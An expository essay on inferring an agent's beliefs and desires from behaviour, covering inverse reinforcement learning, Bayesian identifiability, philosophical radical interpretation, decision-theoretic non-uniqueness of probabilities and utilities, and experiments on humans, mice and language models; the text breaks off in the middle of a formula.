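# Can an agent's psychology be inferred from its physical behaviour alone?

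## What does it mean to infer a mind from behaviour?

Inferring a mind from behaviour means working out what an agent believes, wants and feels, and how it reasons, from what an outside observer can record. People do this every day, and psychologists call the ability theory of mind. Economists do something similar when they estimate consumers' preferences from their purchases. Computer scientists have a formal version, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program searches for goals that would explain a series of observed actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) reviews IRL as a possible mechanism for theory of mind, in which rewards represent desires and a model of the world represents beliefs.

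They also repeat the original formulation of the problem by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who named IRL. The observer receives measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses if needed, and a model of its environment if available. The task is to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. This formulation goes well beyond behaviour, since it allows the observer to use data about the agent's senses and environment, and it assumes, without observing it, that the agent is optimising something.

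### A walk past a café

An observer sees a person leave the office each morning, walk past an open café, and buy coffee at another café two streets farther on. The person may prefer the farther café. They may not know that the nearer one is open, perhaps because it stood empty for months. Or they may have started going to the farther café when there was no other and now go out of habit, perhaps without really choosing it.

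Physical behaviour is anything an observer can record from outside before assigning it a meaning, such as the walk and the order at the counter. It includes emitted signals, even those from a completely unknown sender, as in stories about alien messages. Psychology covers the agent's beliefs, desires, feelings and ways of reasoning.

A policy is the complete rule for what an agent does in each situation, including situations that never come up. The walker's policy covers rainy mornings, mornings when the far café is shut, and the morning when somebody puts a large sign outside the near one. The observer has seen what the walker does in only a few of the situations the policy covers. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the agent values it. For example, it might assign 10 to a coffee at the far café, 7 to one at the near café, and minus 1 to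 each extra street. With two extra streets to walk, the far café scores 8 and the near one 7.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Each of the three explanations of the walk is a different pair of planner and reward function. The walker with a preference values the far café more and plans well. The uninformed walker may like the two coffees equally and dislike walking, but plans with out-of-date information about the street. The habitual walker's planner hardly depends on the reward function, so almost any set of likes and dislikes could fit the same walk.

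People come up with this kind of range of explanations on their own. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 people a map on which someone goes to a doughnut shop even though another branch is closer to his starting point, and asked them to write down why. Some wrote that he did not know about the closer shop. Others thought he might like the farther one better, or that he had set out for a vegetarian café and gave in to temptation on the way.

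### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Inverse inference means working backwards from behaviour to the hidden states that produced it, using a model of how such states produce behaviour. The standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis about the agent's mind and D is the observed behaviour. P(H) is the prior, the probability the observer gives the hypothesis before seeing the behaviour. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of that behaviour if the hypothesis is true. P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the behaviour. Dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one. Evans and colleagues apply the same rule with an H that describes a whole agent: its beliefs, its utilities, how it discounts the future and how noisy its choices are.

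Suppose the walker skips coffee one morning in five, for reasons unrelated to either café. A walker who prefers the far café, or doesn't know about the near one, goes to the far café on all the remaining mornings, so the likelihood of a far-café morning is 0.8 under either hypothesis. Suppose a walker acting from habit goes to the far café only after leaving the office by the side door, which happens half the time, and otherwise stops at the near café. The likelihood under habit is then half as large, 0.4. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for preference and 0.25 each for ignorance and habit, and then sees the walker at the far café ten mornings in a row.

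| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of one far-café morning | Posterior after 1 morning | Posterior after 10 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.666 |
| Does not know the near one is open | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.333 |
| Acts from habit | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

(For one morning, prior times likelihood gives 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.70, gives the posteriors.)

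Habit becomes very improbable, but the odds between preference and ignorance stay at two to one however many mornings the observer watches. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out the odds form of Bayes' rule for comparing models, in which the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two likelihoods. Preference and ignorance make the observed behaviour equally likely, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A second observer who began at nine to one for ignorance would stay at nine to one, and the two observers could watch together for years without coming any closer on this point.

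The probability of preference rose from 0.50 to 0.67 only because habit dropped out and its share passed to the remaining hypotheses in proportion to what they already had. The rise is therefore not a sign that the walker likes the far café. Sosa and colleagues note that the overall probability of a quantity can shift even when the data cannot identify it, because the data may bear on something connected with it. Habit dropped out in large part because of the side door, not because of the ten mornings alone. If the observer had assumed a habit that runs every morning, its likelihood would also have been 0.8, and none of the three probabilities would have changed.

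A quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, and unidentifiable if different values of it predict exactly the same observations. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949 to distinguish the problem of small samples, which more observations solve, from limits that remain even with infinitely many. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a general check for identifiability. The observer lists every state of affairs under consideration, works out what observations each would produce, and asks whether all those that match the actual observations agree on the quantity of interest. By this check, whether the walker acts from the side-door habit is identifiable, since only the habit, of the three hypotheses, would produce visits to the near café in the long run, but whether the walker likes the far café better is not.

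Whether a record of behaviour identifies a single explanation can depend on what the walker is observed to do. A long record split evenly between the two cafés would single out habit, while a record of visits only to the far café would fit two explanations equally well. It also depends on which explanations are considered. If we include the possibility that the walker owes money to the owner of the near café, the second record fits three.

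### Predicting, explaining and controlling

An observer might want to know where the walker will go tomorrow, why the walker goes there, or how to get the walker into the near café. These aims have different requirements, but people often confuse them.

We can predict tomorrow's walk without knowing whether preference or ignorance explains it, because both explanations give the same forecast. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) makes the corresponding distinction between inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning. An imitator needs only enough pairs of situations and actions to copy the decision rule, and need not assume that the actions serve any purpose.

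Centaur, a neural network trained on more than 10 million trials from about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological tasks, predicted people's behaviour better than the best specialised model of each task. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) accepts the scale of this achievement but disputes that it is a step towards a unified theory of cognition, arguing that it leads to a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that another language model, Llama Maverick, predicted the same kind of data almost as well, with a statistically negligible difference. It calls the inference from similar behaviour to similar underlying computation the "ascription fallacy". These criticisms don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate, but they mean that accuracy alone doesn't show that Centaur works as the human mind does. Evans and colleagues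 give a simpler example of the same problem, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the person values.

Explaining behaviour becomes useful when circumstances change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a lower one would do. As Rawat and Rust recount, economists estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how people with those wants would act under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel would leave most citizens better off. When several accounts of an agent's mind fit its behaviour, they can predict different actions in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable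 and examines what set of actions the agent might then take. For the walker on the morning a sign goes up, that set includes going to either café.

Explaining behaviour by an agent's mental states, unlike predicting it, presupposes a fact about which mental states the agent has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that many similar attributions of belief might yield the same predictions, with possibly no truth about which one a system really holds. The café is an easy case because whether a person knows that a shop is open is about as clear-cut as beliefs get.

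Controlling an agent's behaviour depends on how the agent would respond to a change. If the walker does not know the near café is open, a sign should be enough. If the walker prefers the other café's coffee, the owner may have to cut prices, and if the walker is following a habit, locking the side door might work best. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts the effects of such changes. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places and falsely believe that some are closed. The program estimates each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, and a user can then alter an estimated belief and recompute the likely destination. When a pedestrian's estimated belief was changed to mark a place as unavailable, the predicted probability of going there fell, though in a complex way. An owner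 could also try the sign, the discount and the locked door in turn and keep whatever worked, without explaining the walker's behaviour.

### Watching, intervening and looking inside

Evidence about an agent comes in three grades: passive observation, intervention, and access to the agent's insides.

Observation alone often cannot show what would happen if someone intervened, however much of it there is. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a seller who wonders what would happen if the price doubled. The seller cannot tell from sales records alone, because customers will react to the new price, and they may react differently from how they did when prices rose before. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues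 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions. An observer who assumes which variables influence which can sometimes still calculate the effect, but in the case Pearl works through, the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption.

Suppose the observer now puts a sign outside the near café. A walker who prefers the far café will go into the near one that morning with probability 0.05, and a walker who had not known the near one was open will do so with probability 0.6. If the walker goes in, the Bayes factor is 1 to 12, and the odds, which ten thousand mornings without the sign had left at two to one for preference, become six to one for ignorance.

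Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used all three grades of evidence in one study. Mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. One group trained on the final schedule for two days and another for seven. The groups learned comparably over the training they shared, and a lever press looks much the same whether the mouse is seeking the drink or following a routine. The experimenters then let the mice fill up on the drink they had been working for, and counted presses in a ten-minute test without rewards. Briefly trained mice pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour. Long-trained mice pressed equally in both cases, the usual mark of a habit. In other animals, the team used a drug to silence neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region with a known role in habit, and long-trained mice became sensitive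 to the drink's value again. The team still inferred this shift in control from lever presses.

Testing a mind by intervening means assuming that the intervention changed what the person wants or believes. A sign outside the café, for example, tests nothing if the walker doesn't read it. Earlier experiments tried the same test on people by letting them eat a snack until they were full. Most participants kept responding for the snack, apparently from habit, even after short training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of them still wanted the food, perhaps for later. They replaced snacks with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of the 107 students now behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responding was more common where the devaluation had worked less well.

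Researchers can examine the internal workings of artificial agents relatively directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language-model agent's behaviour and internal representations together, so that an evaluator can judge the agent's choices against how it represents the situation as well as against the actual situation.

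### What "alone" can mean

Whether behaviour alone reveals a mind depends on what "alone" excludes.

"Alone" might exclude all assumptions. We then cannot apply Bayes' rule, because a likelihood is an assumption about how minds produce behaviour. The 0.8 and the 0.4 in the café example did not come from the record. On this reading, an agent's psychology cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove a strong form of this claim for agents who may be irrational.

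A more generous reading allows a simplicity prior, a starting assumption that gives shorter explanations more probability, as a formal version of Occam's razor. This does not obviously help with the walker, because "likes the far one" and "has not noticed the near one" are about equally short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior also fails in general, and that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake.

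"Alone" might instead restrict only the data. The observer may make assumptions about minds that seem reasonable, but gets no self-reports or brain recordings. The observer can still intervene, for example by putting up a sign, because the agent's response is behaviour. In this sense, the answer is a qualified yes. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. That improvement would be hard to explain if the trips carried no information about what travellers want.

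However, these inferences have serious limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that when two reward functions lead to the same policy and the same distribution of observed paths, no method can use those data to tell them apart. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) adds that the estimated reward can absorb the effects of anything a model leaves out. For example, a route model that doesn't account for ignorance would represent the uninformed walker as preferring the far café.

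Doering and colleagues had to assume that the pedestrians' walks result from desires and beliefs of a known kind, that the pedestrians take nearly the shortest path to their goals, and that their beliefs don't change. They are unusually explicit about these assumptions, and they do not argue that behaviour alone identifies the beliefs and desires their program recovers. They could check the program's results because they had specified the pedestrians' minds themselves, and they expect work on real people to need indirect checks.

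## Can beliefs and desires be told apart when only actions are seen?

An action depends on a belief and a desire together, so different combinations of the two can produce the same action. A person might walk to the far café because they prefer it or because they do not know the near one is open. An observer who changes the belief in an explanation can still account for the action by changing the desire to match. Philosophers used this point against behaviourism in the 1950s, and decision theory gives it an exact form.

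### The argument against behaviourism

Analytical behaviourism holds that having a belief is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of believing that one has a dental appointment at 2pm. For an analytical behaviourist, that belief is a set of tendencies, such as the tendency to arrive at the dentist's at 2pm.

Roderick Chisholm objected in 1957 that defining a belief by behaviour relies on other mental states. A patient who believes her dental appointment is at 2pm will arrive then only if she wants to keep it. Another who dreads the drill may have exactly the same belief and stay away. Defining a desire by behaviour has the same problem, since wanting to see the dentist at 2pm brings someone to the surgery only if she believes the appointment is then.

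Peter Geach, one of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's critics (Place 1999), made the same objection in *Mental Acts*, also in 1957. His example was Samuel Johnson, who stood bareheaded in a market place as a penance, waiting for rain. People who expect rain usually look for shelter, so only someone who knew that Johnson wanted to do penance could have recognised from his behaviour that he expected rain.

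The objection shows that mental terms cannot be translated into behavioural ones one at a time, but behaviour is still good evidence about minds. A behaviourist could reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, by paraphrasing many mental terms at once. An observer would then attribute a complete set of beliefs and desires and compare it with everything the agent does. This leaves open whether only one set would fit.

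### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine raised a version of this question about language. He imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist might translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit too, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. If later questions seem to rule out a translation, the linguist can often save it by translating other words differently. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit all the evidence, with no fact about which was correct.

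Donald Davidson extended the problem from meanings to beliefs. If a stranger says what seems to be the sentence for "it is raining" under a clear sky, she may be wrong about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, and so must work out beliefs and meanings at the same time. He compared this with decision theory, where a single choice reflects both how likely the agent thinks each outcome is and how much she values it, and both have to be inferred.

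*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) poses the most general version of the problem. Suppose we know a man called Karl only as a physical system. We know how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. From this we must work out what he believes, desires and means. An observer of behaviour always knows far less than this, so behaviour can't settle any question that the full physical facts leave open.

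David Lewis was asking how physical facts determine mental ones, and used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question. He was also strict about what counts as behaviour. That Karl's fingers move along certain paths and exert certain forces is behaviour. That Karl signs a cheque is already partly an interpretation, because signing requires an intention. (In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because it would be the right question only if Karl were a unique being.)

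Lewis proposed six principles for solving the problem, most of which concern language. Under the rationalisation principle, which bears most directly on action, the interpreter must find beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, ideally by making his actual behaviour the option with the highest expected utility. Both of our walkers pass this test. To choose between them, the interpreter needs a principle about which beliefs and desires are reasonable to attribute.

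### What charity and humanity add

Quine offered the principle of charity as advice to translators. If a translation has a speaker asserting something startlingly false, the translation is probably wrong. Davidson held that we can't interpret anyone at all unless we take them to be largely rational and to have largely true beliefs. In the crudest form of the principle that Lewis considers, the interpreter assumes that Karl shares the interpreter's beliefs and desires wherever the other principles allow. This rules out widespread error, as well as desires the interpreter would find bizarre.

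Richard Grandy named the principle of humanity in 1973. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute to another person the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had in that person's circumstances. The interpreter can therefore attribute understandable mistakes, but not true beliefs that the person had no way of acquiring. Lewis's improved version of charity is similar. He holds that a common method of reasoning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from the other person's evidence to theirs, and that a common set of basic values should do the same for desires.

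The two principles can lead interpreters to different conclusions about what the walker wants, because they support different assumptions about what the walker believes. Suppose the near café stood empty for months and reopened yesterday without a sign. An interpreter who knows this and follows crude charity assumes that the walker also knows the café is open, and concludes that the walker prefers the far one. An interpreter who follows humanity expects anyone who had passed an empty shop for months to think it was still empty, and so has no reason to attribute a preference.

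I think the principle of humanity is the better guide to interpreting people, because it uses what the interpreter knows about how people form their opinions. The interpreter still has to assume that the agent reasons and values things roughly as we do. Lewis accepted that this holds only approximately, since training can change how cautiously Karl generalises or whether he likes raw eel.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that to work out what an agent should believe given her evidence, the interpreter must know how she understood that evidence and what she believed beforehand. But these are among the things the interpreter is trying to discover. They also note that three people with different beliefs and desires would each arrive at a different charitable interpretation of her.

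Lewis was confident that the right principles would leave little about an agent's beliefs and desires undetermined. He wrote, as a credo, that if someone proved that two quite different interpretations fit all the known constraints perfectly, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. Using the mathematics of choice, we can work out what the missing constraints would have to do.

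### Changing a belief without changing a choice

Let s be a possible state of the world, such as rain, and a an action. Let p(s) be the probability the agent gives to the state, and u(s,a) the value the agent puts on taking the action in that state. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s,a)

where the sum runs over all the states. Now pick any positive number k(s) for each state, and define a different agent by

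p′(s) = p(s) × k(s) / K, where K = Σ p(s) × k(s)

u′(s,a) = u(s,a) / k(s)

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to one. When we multiply p′ by u′, the k(s) cancels, so the new agent's expected utility for every action is EU(a)/K. K is the same for all actions, so both agents rank the actions in the same order and make the same choices. Noise in the agent's choices does not help the observer much. A noisily rational agent's choices also depend on the size of the differences in expected utility, but multiplying every u′ by K makes the two agents' expected utilities equal, so they also make mistakes at the same rate.

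Ada and Ben are each deciding whether to buy an umbrella. Ada thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and the umbrella would be worth 50 coins to her if it rained. Ben thinks the chance is 50%, and the umbrella would be worth 20 coins to him if it rained. Since 0.2 × 50 and 0.5 × 20 are both 10, each will pay up to 10 coins.

An observer might try to separate beliefs from desires by offering a ticket that pays 10 coins if it rains. If a coin is worth the same to Ada and Ben in any weather, Ada will pay up to 2 coins for the ticket because she thinks the chance of rain is 20%, and Ben will pay up to 5 because he thinks it is 50%. Cleo shares Ben's beliefs but makes the same choices as Ada, because a coin is worth 0.4 units to her on a wet day and 1.6 on a dry one. The observer therefore can't tell from Cleo's choices whether she has Ada's beliefs or values coins differently in wet and dry weather.

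| | Chance of rain | Umbrella's value in rain | Coin's value, wet / dry | Most paid for umbrella | Most paid for ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 50 | 1 / 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 50% | 20 | 1 / 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Cleo | 50% | 20 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 10 | 2 |

For Cleo, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2, while a coin paid in advance costs her 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1. We get her beliefs and desires from Ada's by setting k to 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather. Cleo and Ada would also make the same choice about any other bet on the weather, whatever its stakes.

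Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which probabilities and utilities attach to the same propositions. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this theory leaves a similar gap. In their example, a woman called Karla considers two possibilities: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. Even if Karla satisfies Jeffrey's axioms and the interpreter knows every choice she would make, the interpreter cannot tell which possibility she thinks is more likely.

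In Jeffrey's theory the adjustment is p′(X) = p(X) × (1 + c × u(X)) and u′(X) = u(X) / (1 + c × u(X)), where a proposition certain to be true has utility 0 and c is small enough to keep 1 + c × u(X) positive. Suppose Karla gives London a probability of 0.30 and a utility of 2, and Copenhagen a probability of 0.33 and a utility of 1. If c is 0.25, London's probability becomes 0.45 and Copenhagen's about 0.41. London is now the more probable of the two, but the products of probability and utility are still 0.60 and 0.33. If utility had no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 would keep 1 + c × u(X) positive for every proposition, so her probabilities would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such unlimited preferences, or that anyone should need them to have beliefs.

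### Savage's theorem and its price

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that choices can determine unique probabilities if they satisfy a stronger set of axioms. His method starts from constant acts, which deliver the same consequence in every state. Suppose an agent prefers a good prize for certain to a bad one for certain. The observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. One pays the good prize if it rains and the bad prize otherwise, and the other pays the good prize if there is a train strike and the bad prize otherwise. The prizes are the same, so an agent who takes the bet on rain must think rain more likely than a strike. The observer can turn this ranking of events by likelihood into numerical probabilities by comparing enough events, including finely divided ones.

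This works only if the value of a prize does not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Savage's theory assumes this, so it would represent Cleo, like Ada, as giving rain a 20% probability. Critics call this the problem of state-dependent utility. The problem also matters in practice, because money may be worth much less to people when they are too ill to spend it, and an insurer who inferred people's beliefs about illness from their bets would get those beliefs wrong.

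The problem remains even when an agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example involving dollars and yen. In a simple version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first event and receiving a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant value to her, she thinks the events equally likely. But she is therefore also indifferent between 100 yen in the first event and 150 yen in the second. If yen have constant value to her, she gives the first event a probability of 60%. Her choices fit both assumptions, so an observer has to decide which currency has constant value to her before inferring what she believes.

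Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 that probabilities can still be unique when values depend on the state, provided the observer also knows the agent's preferences under hypothetical probabilities. For example, the observer would need to know what Cleo would choose if she thought rain was 70% likely. It is reasonable to ask her this if she can answer, but her answer would add information that her actual choices do not contain.

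Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that constant acts may be impossible. In their example, Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, so Savage's theory requires her to have preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether humanity dies out or survives for another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reduced the number of constant acts required to two, but the example is still a problem with only two.

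Other repairs add different information. James Joyce treats comparative belief, being more confident of one thing than another, as a basic fact alongside preference. This gives unique probabilities by assuming part of what the observer wanted to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An observer can offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice she could make would reveal which conditional she prefers.

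These objections count against Lewis's hope that general principles of rationality would be enough to identify any agent's beliefs and desires. They matter less to an experimenter who wants to know what particular people believe about a particular thing, because the experimenter can make sure the payoffs are known.

### Measuring beliefs when the payoffs are known

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments in which students guessed which of two cages some balls had come from. In the California version, two-thirds of the balls in cage A were of a given type, and half of those in cage B were. The experimenters chose a cage at random, with a stated probability of one-third, one-half or two-thirds for A, then drew six balls from it with replacement and showed them to the students. Some students earned a $10 bonus if they were right on a randomly selected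 trial, and nobody learned the answers until the end.

Since a correct guess of either cage pays the same, a student who guesses A presumably thinks A more likely. Mu and colleagues assumed that the student forms a belief by the rule

log odds of A = β₀ + β₁ × (log of the Bayes factor) + β₂ × (log of the prior odds)

plus some random error in choosing. The Bayes factor here compares A with B. A perfect user of Bayes' rule has β₀ = 0 and β₁ = β₂ = 1. For 221 students, the estimates were 0.05, 2.38 and 1.86. The typical student therefore gave the sample too much weight compared with the prior, a bias that psychologists call the representativeness heuristic.

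Suppose A has a prior probability of one-third and five of the six balls are of its more common type. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 58%, while the estimated weights imply that the typical student believes it is 77%. Mu and colleagues also fitted a model in which the random error enters the student's calculation rather than the final choice, with the size of the error fixed by convention. This model gave weights of 1.05 and 0.97, which put the belief at about 61%, and they could no longer reject Bayes' rule. The model with error in the final choice fitted the guesses much better, which is a reason to prefer it, but the estimated belief still depends heavily on where the observer assumes mistakes arise.

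Even when the payoffs are known, the choices of a student who never slipped would show only which cage seemed more likely, not how much more likely. Multiplying β₁ and β₂ by the same positive number makes beliefs more or less extreme without moving any of them across 50%, so the choices would stay the same. Random slips help in theory, because people slip more often when they are less sure. Mu and colleagues prove that the beliefs are identifiable if there are slips and the experiment uses priors arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. In practice, they found the evidence weak. A student with weights of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.2 makes almost the same choices as one with weights of 0.008 and a noise level of 0.002, although the second student's beliefs barely move from 50%.

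The analysis therefore concentrates on how good the decisions were, which can be measured without knowing anyone's beliefs. In two sets of experiments, people's win rate was more than 96% of that of a perfect user of Bayes' rule. In one of these sets, run in Wisconsin, the language model GPT-3.5 did 12.1% worse than people, and the later GPT-4o did 1% better.

### Stating the odds instead

An experimenter can also fix an agent's beliefs by offering lotteries with stated odds, and then measure its values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested how much this helps. The study describes an agent by its beliefs, utilities and sensitivity, which is how reliably it picks the option with the higher expected utility. When the odds are unknown, choices reflect beliefs and utilities only through the expected utility of each option. An agent that expects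 a good result more strongly but values it less therefore makes almost the same choices as one that expects it less but values it more. In simulations where the true answers were known, Helzner recovered sensitivity well, but estimates of beliefs and utilities remained imprecise.

When a lottery's odds are stated, we don't have to infer the agent's beliefs about them. Suppose there are three outcomes, and we set the utility of the worst at 0 and the best at 1. Only the middle outcome's utility is then unknown, and choices among sufficiently varied lotteries will eventually determine it. Helzner proves this, but also shows that lottery choices can help little in practice. Over 100 simulated experiments, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with 25 lottery choices narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by about 0.8% and did not detectably reduce the error. The lotteries were not designed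 for this purpose. A choice between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and worst would reveal more, because it shows whether the middle outcome's utility is above or below 0.5.

Helzner also applied the version without lotteries to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024. They chose among insurance claims and among gambles on urns, making about 300 choices at each of five settings of randomness. Their beliefs could not have been identified from any number of choices among the same items. Describing the beliefs took 64 unknown numbers for the claims and 96 for the urns, but the 30 items in each task supplied only 29 independent comparisons of expected utility. Sensitivity was easier to study, and the randomness setting detectably affected it in two of the four combinations of model and task.

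### False beliefs that look like bad decisions

People can be wrong about what their actions will do, as well as about which state the world is in. An observer who misses this may mistake a sensible person for an irrational one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for estimating people's beliefs about the effects of their actions. The observer watches someone perform tasks with known goals, assumes that the person chooses nearly the best actions given their beliefs about how the world works, and searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable.

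A single task is not enough to identify someone's beliefs, even when their goal is known. If they are trying to reach a flag, whatever they do is consistent with believing that every action takes them straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different goals, since a belief that explains every move towards one flag will fail for the others. They also tried assuming that people expect only things that could really happen, which improved the estimates when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

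The researchers then used the estimated beliefs to infer unknown goals. In a simulated grid world, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method recovered the wrong rewards when it assumed that the agent knew the real rules, but accurate rewards when it used the agent's estimated beliefs about them. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first. The order mattered because using tasks with known goals held desire fixed while the researchers measured belief.

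Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Using their method, Reddy and colleagues found that the players' actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. They then built an assistant that took each player's action, predicted where it would lead in the slower game, and replaced it with the action that would lead there in the real one. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They went from 18 actions a minute to 84, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

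The improvement is good evidence that the estimate captured something useful about the players, but weaker evidence that they had false beliefs about gravity. Nobody could check those beliefs directly, and the assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to compute. The players' mistake would then be in their planning rather than their beliefs, and the slower game would explain their play equally well.

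## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover from a rational agent?

Researchers designed inverse reinforcement learning to infer the desires of an agent that knows how its surroundings work and plans well. This is the easiest case for an observer, since only the desires are unknown. Even here, the agent's choices show only how much better one action is than another in the long run. They don't show how much of that difference comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads.

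### The agent's problem and the observer's

The usual model of an agent acting over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward r(s,a) for each action in each state, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Dora spends her days in two cafés, a near one (state A) and a far one (state B). Each hour she either stays or moves to the other café, and her moves always succeed. Her reward is 1 for an hour sitting in the far café, 0 for an hour sitting in the near one, and −1 for an hour spent moving. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 to her if it comes in an hour and 0.81 if it comes in two.

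Dora wants the policy with the highest total discounted reward. She can find it from the long-run value of each action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β × Σ p(s'|s,a) × V(s')

Here V(s') is the value of doing as well as possible from the next state onwards. Staying at the far café for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving from the near café gives Dora a reward of −1 and puts her at the far café an hour later, so it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Waiting an hour before moving is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Dora therefore moves at once and stays at the far café.

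The observer has the opposite problem of inferring Dora's rewards from her behaviour. They see which café she is in and what she does, know where each action leads, and usually assume a value for β. The question is whether they can then identify the rewards from her policy.

### Zero rewards and noisy choices

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000. They looked for reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other action ever has a higher long-run value. A reward function that is zero everywhere always passes this test, because if nothing matters to Dora, whatever she does is optimal.

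To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives the observer a definite answer, but the preference comes from the researchers rather than the data. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues also objected that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, and that the recorded features of a situation omit things people care about. If so, it is unreasonable to expect the observed behaviour to clearly outperform the alternatives under any one reward function.

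Ziebart and colleagues' alternative, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the agent is noisily rational. The probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

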